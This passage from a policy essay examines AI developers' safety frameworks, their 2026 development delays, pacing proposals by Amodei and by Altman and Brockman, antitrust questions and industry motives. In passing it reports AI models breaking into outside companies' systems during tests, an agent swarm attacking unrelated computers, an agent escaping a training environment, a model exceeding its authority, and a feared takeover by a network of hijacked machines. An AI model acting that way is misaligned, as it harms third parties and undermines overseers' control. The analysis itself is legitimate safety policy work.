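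Other tests are slow because people have to do something in the real world. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these results don't prove that the risk is high. To find out, Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An AI company that tests for only a few days has to rely mostly on the quick tests that Anthropic found inconclusive.

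Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. Judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic probably finished training two new models during the eleven weeks METR spent there. If models keep arriving at that rate, even a patient reviewer will usually be describing the previous model.

Altman wrote in September 2026 that the older frameworks had concentrated on releasing finished models, and that OpenAI now starts earlier. It prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model notably more capable. This addresses dangers that arise during training, which a test just before release would miss, and gives reviewers something to examine before the company has a finished product to sell. But it doesn't show how long reviewers spend on it.

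### When Anthropic reached its own threshold

The best test of a framework is what a developer does when its own models reach a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is either a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or "dramatic acceleration", which means AI capabilities advance as far in one year as they normally would in two.

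The definition requires two years' worth of progress in one year, which researchers don't necessarily achieve by becoming twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year. The acceleration must also plausibly come in large part from automation and look likely to lead to further acceleration.

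Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report. It specified that AI wouldn't count as meeting the threshold if it only kept progress steady while other sources of progress ran out. The revision probably didn't affect the dispute that followed, even though its timing looks convenient, because METR found that the overall pace of progress had increased.

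Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't reached a factor of two by July.

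METR published its findings on 5 November. That day, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the findings and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already passed the threshold, according to thezvi. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish neither accepted nor rejected this. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood, according to ETV Bharat.

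Anthropic's prospectus changed faster than that:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It might "imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models |

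On 9 November, the day before the last of these, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Acting on expectations is sensible when benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened. But METR couldn't publish the company's forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the expectation behind the decision.

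Cotra and Anthropic therefore both concluded, for different reasons, that the company had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. One might have expected a company eager to show that its framework works to publicise this more widely than in an amended filing.

The second version of Anthropic's policy, as amended in March 2025, required safeguards if there was dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without them. The third version instead lists plans, including ambitious security research, regular alignment checks on its models, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for misbehaviour by staff or AI. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry have security strong enough to keep out well-funded attackers, but says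 it can't commit to that alone.

Anthropic rewrote its if-then rule eight and a half months before it reached the threshold. Under the new rule, reaching the threshold required Anthropic to stop only if it also had a significant lead. The rule didn't require the six-week delay in pretraining that Anthropic chose to make.

### Better models inside than outside

A framework that mainly governs releases does not cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. Anthropic finished training the first of the three internal models in METR's study in July, more than three months before METR published. It finished the second in August or September and the third in September or October. Staff who used the best of the three said they were about twice as productive as they had reported being with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

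People who could see only public models noticed the change late. The newsletter thezvi points out that a chart of Anthropic's public models is consistent with a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but that the internal models rule this out. In its documentation for recent models, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and then at about 1.7 times. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, which matches METR's figure.

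The gap between internal and public models may be growing, but this is less certain. METR's evidence covers one company, and METR also lists an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, so keeping models in-house isn't new. Labs probably have a stronger incentive to do it now, though, because a model that speeds up research is valuable to a lab even if no customer uses it.

A close rival gives a lab reasons both to release sooner and to wait. Waiting may lose the lab customers, since buyers quickly move to newer models, but releasing lets competitors copy the model by training on its outputs. A developer that keeps its best model private for an extra three months may be testing it carefully, or using it to build the next one while rivals have nothing to imitate. So a late release isn't evidence of caution unless the lab also limits what it does with the model internally.

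Anthropic's policy covers some internal use. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must include internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But each report may stop 30 days before publication, so a model that staff begin to use just after that cutoff could go without a full risk report for about seven months. To close most of this gap, Anthropic promises a shorter analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already described. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when people start using the model.

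### Broken, rewritten or kept

In the strict sense, a developer breaks a promise if the promise's conditions are met and the developer doesn't do what its current policy requires. By that standard, OpenAI hasn't broken its charter clause or its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic didn't break its promise to pause. OpenAI never acknowledged a rival that met the charter's conditions for stepping aside, and it hasn't announced lowering any safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic removed its promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

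The strict standard is too lenient on the companies. A company makes a promise in advance because it will later want to do something else, so a promise it can cancel just before the date barely constrains it. The promise to define ASL-4 is the clearest example, because Anthropic dropped part of it within two months of needing it. The promise to pause is a harder case, because Anthropic changed it openly, explained why, and did so while the danger was still some months away. People who had joined or supported the company because of the original wording could still reasonably feel let down.

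Anthropic kept its promise to put ASL-3 safeguards in place, and the filters it built for them have remained through every later version of the policy. It reached its goal for automated jailbreak testing almost three months early. These promises took money and staff time, but Anthropic could keep them without letting a competitor overtake it. Anthropic or OpenAI would have lost its place in the race by pausing or helping a rival. These few cases suggest that a close rival puts promises to wait at much greater risk than promises to build better safeguards. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to rivals, because the promises to wait were also the hardest to define and the furthest from being needed.

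Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei now wants the law to enforce what voluntary policies couldn't, arguing that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants the government to be able to block training when capabilities outrun safeguards. His proposed law would also make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

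## When do developers slow down?

Developers held back models over safety concerns years before Amodei proposed his 14-day wait. Most of these delays have lasted weeks or months, and the developer itself has nearly always decided when to end them.

### Before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the complete model in November. Two recent graduates had already published a model of the same size in August, so OpenAI's caution kept the technology from the public for about six months.

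Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Apparently Anthropic was willing to delay a launch that would have sped up the field, but became less willing once another company had already sped it up.

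In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, although he had incorporated X.AI about two weeks earlier. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, also signed. His company released a new language model in April, but it was far weaker than GPT-4, so the release didn't break the letter's terms. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis didn't sign. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and no leading lab announced a pause in response to it.

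### The delays of 2026

The delays of 2026 were more frequent, and most of them followed something a model had done or could do.

| Delay | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos | The model's hacking abilities | General release | February to June | Limited access | Anyone can see what is on sale, but only Anthropic knows when the model was ready |
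| Anthropic's summer halts | Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Product launches | Anthropic |
| OpenAI in August | A larger incident of the same kind, and signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning for models due for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Work that met stricter controls | OpenAI |
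| OpenAI in September | An agent escaped a closed training environment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No public end date | Work on less capable models | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model sometimes exceeded its authority in internal tests | The public release planned for October | No new date reported | GPT-6 Astra | Anyone can see what is on sale, but only OpenAI has the test results |
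| Anthropic's next model | No incident, but Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Small-scale research and two model launches | Anthropic, which also told investors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No incident, but fear of runaway self-improvement | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Safety and security research | Anthropic, and perhaps outside evaluators |

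The August dates come from OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, adds that OpenAI slowed its broader development. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, so the delay to customers was probably only weeks. Anthropic described its summer halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

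The September pause may have been the most serious, but its length is unclear. OpenAI referred to it in the past tense on 30 November without saying when, or whether, all the paused work had resumed. The outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer because the product was never released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers stopped it.

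Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos was the longest of those with a known end. But according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

In autumn Anthropic slowed several stages of its work. Besides moving pretraining to January, it delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it also postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse. Amodei acknowledged that holding models back had caused "costly delays", as translated in TVN24's *Anthropic wstrzymuje premiery nowych modeli AI*.

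Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but has continued small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Deutscher (2026) therefore goes a little too far in describing Anthropic as having paused the model's development in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

Anthropic says it used the extra weeks for safety and security work. It moved dozens of technical staff to this work from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. It also set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers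 that number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. It is hard to say how much safer the company is without knowing how serious these issues were.

### What changed Amodei's mind

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them could teach researchers little about the dangers of more advanced AI. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people build it badly. A year of delay would therefore reduce the risk much more now than in 2023.

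That argument alone isn't a reason to slow down now, since next year's models will presumably teach researchers even more. So Amodei also gives two reasons to think the danger is close. One is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other is the July incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. He asks every lab to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

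The Anthropic co-founder's September plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He would use the time gained to work on alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and more careful day-to-day operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

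In November Amodei repeated that stopping is both impossible and a bad idea. Only one of the reasons he gave, the fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first, would no longer apply if everyone stopped together. In January, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, he had said he would prefer a pause that all competitors joined, so it isn't clear whether he now thinks even a universal pause would be a bad idea. thezvi asks him to answer that directly, and presumes that he would still oppose a full pause.

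### A speed limit on self-improvement

By the end of November Amodei had turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Labs would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party it licenses, would test models and audit labs, and regulators could block a release or internal use.
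- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab.
- Labs would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block the training or use of models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards.

The waiting period is the most unusual of these. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it is meant to keep a self-reinforcing process from accelerating out of control while people study each new model.

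Suppose a lab needs a certain number of days to build each generation of AI, and can't start one until the waiting period after the previous one ends. The table shows how many generations it could build in a year.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

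A 14-day wait between models has little effect while building each one takes months. The effect grows as AI takes over the work and builds models faster. If a generation took one day, the wait would cut the number of generations by more than 90%. The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so four large improvements a year could still mean faster progress than today.

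### OpenAI's limit on the gap between AI and people

Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Labs would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods, or people themselves, improved.

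Amodei has a similar principle about thresholds, but the two companies seem to disagree about what dangers would remain if alignment succeeded. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore have a reason to limit how intelligent AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period only slows the increase.

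Like Amodei, they reject a stop. They expect AI to help with science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks, and they want several companies to succeed because competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But they are worried that models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown, so they would make monitoring the main condition for crossing the first threshold.

Their preferred yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

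perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score is better. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive.

Perplexity is harder to saturate than a test with a maximum score, and labs can compare scores if they all use the same unseen text. But it fits the rest of the proposal poorly, because its scores don't translate easily into "how smart relative to people". Language models already predict text better than people do, and Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that this was true even of fairly small ones. Perplexity also mostly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at long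 tasks, such as breaking into a computer, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI does say that labs should use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check on the labs and what would happen to a lab that cheated. Amodei's version is more specific about the waiting period and about giving a regulator the power to block models, but he hasn't published a bill either.

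### Why both ask for shared rules

Suppose a lab is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. A six-week delay halves its lead, and a second eliminates it. If the rival also waits six weeks each time, the lead stays at 12 weeks and both labs get 12 more weeks for safety. A lab might therefore welcome a rule that forces it to wait, if the rule also binds every other lab.

OpenAI makes this argument from its own experience, saying that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It gives the September pause as an example. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written on 6 September that the industry must either ensure that monitoring and alignment keep up with faster progress or coordinate to slow down.

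Shared American rules help less with competition from China. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, a joint six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the American lead, which is tolerable. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. He wants to hold them back with controls on chip exports, better security and a crackdown on distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers gain about seven months from following American work, which suggests that slower American progress would also hold them back somewhat, but probably not by a year or two.

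The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises him for asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a country that is behind sprints while the leader pauses. A greater fear of catastrophe stops that country from sprinting, but a shortage of chips doesn't. On this reasoning, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more to bring about a slowdown than export controls.

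### Competition law and foreign governments

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to train fewer models, they might violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research more leniently but offers only partial protection. A company that signed such an agreement could also face problems over its trade secrets or its duties to shareholders.

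Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Without a waiver, a lab can still slow down alone and hope that the others copy it, as OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Labs can also ask for a law that makes every lab wait, which needs no agreement between competitors. Competition law therefore explains some of Amodei's shift from industry coordination in September to legislation in November. It also gives labs both a legitimate reason and a convenient excuse for not having a joint pause already.

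Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed the September plan. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to keep Washington's monopoly on advanced AI.

Even governments willing to agree on limits would struggle to check on each other. Amodei sketched four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, with a speed limit on AI self-improvement near the top. The New Indian Express compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre where an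 AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

### Pressure from staff

In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin lists it among the calls that OpenAI's November proposal built on. Amodei adopted the slogan "Pacing the Frontier", which employees had already made popular, in the title of his September essay and linked to the letter's website.

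Two people resigned from Anthropic shortly before that essay. Jon Benton left around the start of September and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Coxon, whose warning Hubinger endorsed, resigned about a week before the essay. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, when Anthropic was about two months from selling shares. Giving up that money suggests that he believed his warning.

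It is difficult to tell how much staff influenced the delays. Amodei doesn't mention them among his reasons for changing his mind, and the July incident alarmed executives as well as employees. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI in the weeks before he endorsed it. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after researchers raised concerns about it. Researchers have unusual bargaining power because they are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them. But a researcher who leaves for a less careful lab may speed that lab up, so threatening to resign is more useful to a cautious employee than resigning.

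### Is it too little?

Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The table of waiting periods partly supports this. A lab that now needs 90 days to build each generation could still speed up under a 60-day wait if AI cut the work to a few days. Amodei replies that 14 days is a first experiment, that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that a regulator could extend the legal minimum. An extension could prevent the acceleration Yoon fears if the regulator acted promptly, but probably not if it waited for proof of danger.

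Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. A licence might then give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any rule based on tests, including OpenAI's thresholds, but less so for a fixed waiting period, which doesn't require anyone to assess a model's dangers.

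Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations. A ban would avoid having to decide when a model is safe enough, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence. The ban also wouldn't bind China.

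### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

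Tech Trenches accepts that something really changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement is legally risky. Evaluators inside the company could check the rest, but thezvi says their access still falls short of what Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The evaluators may also have mixed incentives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. A public record of which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days, with sensitive details removed, would settle more doubts than another promise.

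### New models kept coming out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, when pretraining of the next model was already on hold. Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic kept to its schedule for the products that would sell that quarter and delayed a training run that nobody could see.

Amodei had said from the start that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, so these launches don't contradict him. But they do make the pretraining delay look cheaper. A model that begins training in January instead of November couldn't have earned anything in 2026 either way. The hold on general releases is better evidence of restraint because it affects models that Anthropic could sell now. It is also the measure about which the company has said least: it ends when Anthropic gets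 better at detecting misuse, and there is no date. (The shares rose on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that afternoon.)

Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, wants people to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it has supported was a draft it circulated in October. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model under that draft, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for a regulator with much broader powers and said federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

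He may have changed his mind, or the company may have been asking Congress for what it thought would pass. He has promised to make the new principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, but suggests that a fair test would be to write the bill the essay describes and see whether the company supports it.

### Would the rules protect large firms?

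The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, much as Andreessen argued that regulation would. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says incumbents would write the rules and then shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for the same audits with much less money. The waiting period would probably burden the leader more than its followers. It applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, so the leader would have to wait before building on its advance. A follower that had only caught up might not have to wait, depending on how Congress defined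 an advance. A company that wanted only to protect its position would be better off asking for expensive audits and no waiting period.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. A government that could block any model could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Clear criteria and appeals to the courts would limit the abuse but slow decisions somewhat.

### What Google, Meta and xAI did

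Hassabis said Amodei's September essay pointed to the "right path forward". In July, Hassabis had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. But he had stopped running DeepMind day to day in August, so his endorsement didn't commit Google to anything. Google then kept releasing its Gemini 4 models. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. 9to5Google reported that Google restricted initial access to one of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced it.

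Zuckerberg didn't support an industry-wide slowdown, but he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security. Meta arguably did more to slow down than developers that gave the idea more support, though it isn't clear how long the delay lasted.

Musk agreed with Amodei. In July he had proposed that labs give competitors early access to new models so they could look for security risks before release. xAI doesn't seem to have announced any delay of its own. All three companies signed the White House accord of 29 September, which asks for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force and doesn't require anyone to build AI more slowly.

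### What came before the real delays

Five of the seven delays in the table came after a company found dangerous behaviour or abilities in its own models. Warnings about future models rarely led to delays before this autumn, as the fate of the 2023 letter suggests. But finding such behaviour doesn't guarantee a delay. After a newspaper's inquiry, Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. It released the Gemini 4 models within two months of the disclosure, though it may have tightened its safeguards in the meantime without saying so.

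The companies that waited also had other new models to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic launched two models in November while pretraining of its next one was on hold. A lab whose best product was already a year old would find it much harder to shelve a model or pause pretraining.

No company that slowed down waited for its rivals to agree to do the same. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down only if every competitor did too, but by November it was slowing down alone. Companies can therefore delay briefly without shared rules, but they may need them for a long delay, because every delay with a known end was about as long as the company's lead or shorter. The longest was the four-month delay of Mythos, which Amodei says used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Armstrong and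 colleagues' model of a race predicts roughly this pattern, because in it a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

These cases come from two companies and include only delays that became public. Nobody knows how often a lab considered waiting and decided against it. A better test will come in January, when Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if its security and alignment aren't good enough. If Anthropic led by about three months in November, the first delay may have used up half of that lead, and another six weeks could use up the rest.

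## Is it the belief or ordinary competition that drives them?

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. An executive might make that decision out of fear of the next model, or to look responsible eleven days after a stock-market listing. An executive might also sincerely believe six weeks was enough, but have come to believe it because a longer wait would hurt the company. A single decision isn't enough to tell these motives apart. Comparing many decisions by companies whose leaders disagree about AI works somewhat better.

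### What each explanation predicts

The *belief explanation* is that the labs' leaders act as they do because they think transformative AI is near and that they can influence it. The *competition explanation* is that they would act much the same way if they were selling any other product, and that the talk of transformation is publicity. The *motivated-belief explanation* is that their belief is sincere, but they came to hold it because it suited the work they already wanted to do.

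| What to look at | Belief | Competition | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the same business whose leaders disagree about AI | They act differently | They act alike | Each leader's opinion suits the company |
| Private talk | As alarmed as public talk | Less alarmed | As alarmed |
| A belief that would cost money | Leaders act on it | Leaders drop it | Leaders find reasons why it doesn't apply yet |
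| The original reason for building disappears | They stop or change course | They carry on | They carry on and find a new reason |

Competition could explain the labs' behavior even if everyone involved is sincere. A lab needs investors and suppliers of computing power, and both want a return. A founder who turns down too much revenue soon can't afford to stay at the frontier, so the labs that remain there may behave like profit-seekers whatever their founders believe. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, expected September's calls for a slowdown to fail because of business pressure. Rediff quotes him: "You cannot stop these models from getting better."

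### The same market, different beliefs

Some companies that talk less about superintelligence plan to outspend rivals that talk about it more, which suggests that belief doesn't drive spending. Amazon plans to spend more this year than any of its rivals, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Microsoft plans to spend more than Meta, though Nadella said in 2023 that AGI didn't worry him. But his colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who used to lead Microsoft's consumer AI, said in February 2026 that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*.

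Meta's spending has grown a little faster than its rivals' since Zuckerberg set up its superintelligence group in June 2025, but it was already growing quickly before then. In January 2025, Meta forecast that its capital spending would rise from $39 billion in 2024 to between $60 billion and $65 billion in 2025. It ended up spending $72 billion, and it expects to roughly double that in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together expect to spend about three-quarters more in 2026 than they did in 2025.

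The timing also fits ordinary competition. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April 2025, and a company that has fallen behind has a reason to reorganise regardless of what it believes about AI. Zuckerberg's beliefs may not have changed abruptly, since he had said in January 2024 that Meta aimed to build general intelligence.

Meta's hiring changed more than its construction plans did. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose founder came to run the new group, and reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million. A company might pay that much because it believes a small team could decide the future, or because its product is weak and few people know how to train a better one.

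Meta's attitude to regulation hardly changed. In July 2025, the month of Zuckerberg's letter about superintelligence, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Two months later, Meta started a super PAC to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Apparently, expecting superintelligence soon doesn't make an executive want regulation unless he also fears superintelligence.

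Apple behaves much as a sceptic would. It spent only about $13 billion on capital projects in the year to September 2025, and it has arranged to use Google's models in Siri. But Apple mainly sells devices and doesn't rent out computing, so its business alone could explain this, whatever its leaders believe.

Nvidia profits when AI labs rush, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, thinks talk of AI doom is harmful. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Both men's opinions suit their companies, as the motivated-belief explanation predicts, but people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe.

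Similar spending by sceptics and believers doesn't show that belief has no effect, because sceptics may be supplying believers. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia sell to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders expect transformative AI. If a sceptical executive builds a data centre because Anthropic has signed a contract for it, the executive is responding to ordinary customer demand, but the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders helped create that demand.

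### Who gave up profit or control

The companies differ more in how they limit profit and control. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and left a non-profit in charge. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic's founders were ceding control of the board to outside experts who would have only a limited financial interest in the company's success. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and Meta have nothing comparable. Founders who expected to build an ordinary software business would have had little reason to accept such limits.

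Both labs' limits look weaker now. OpenAI dropped its profit cap when it restructured in October 2025. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders will together hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice in running the company. Founder control by itself is weak evidence of a mission, because Zuckerberg also holds most of the votes at Meta. It could protect a decision to race from shareholder pressure just as well as a decision to pause.

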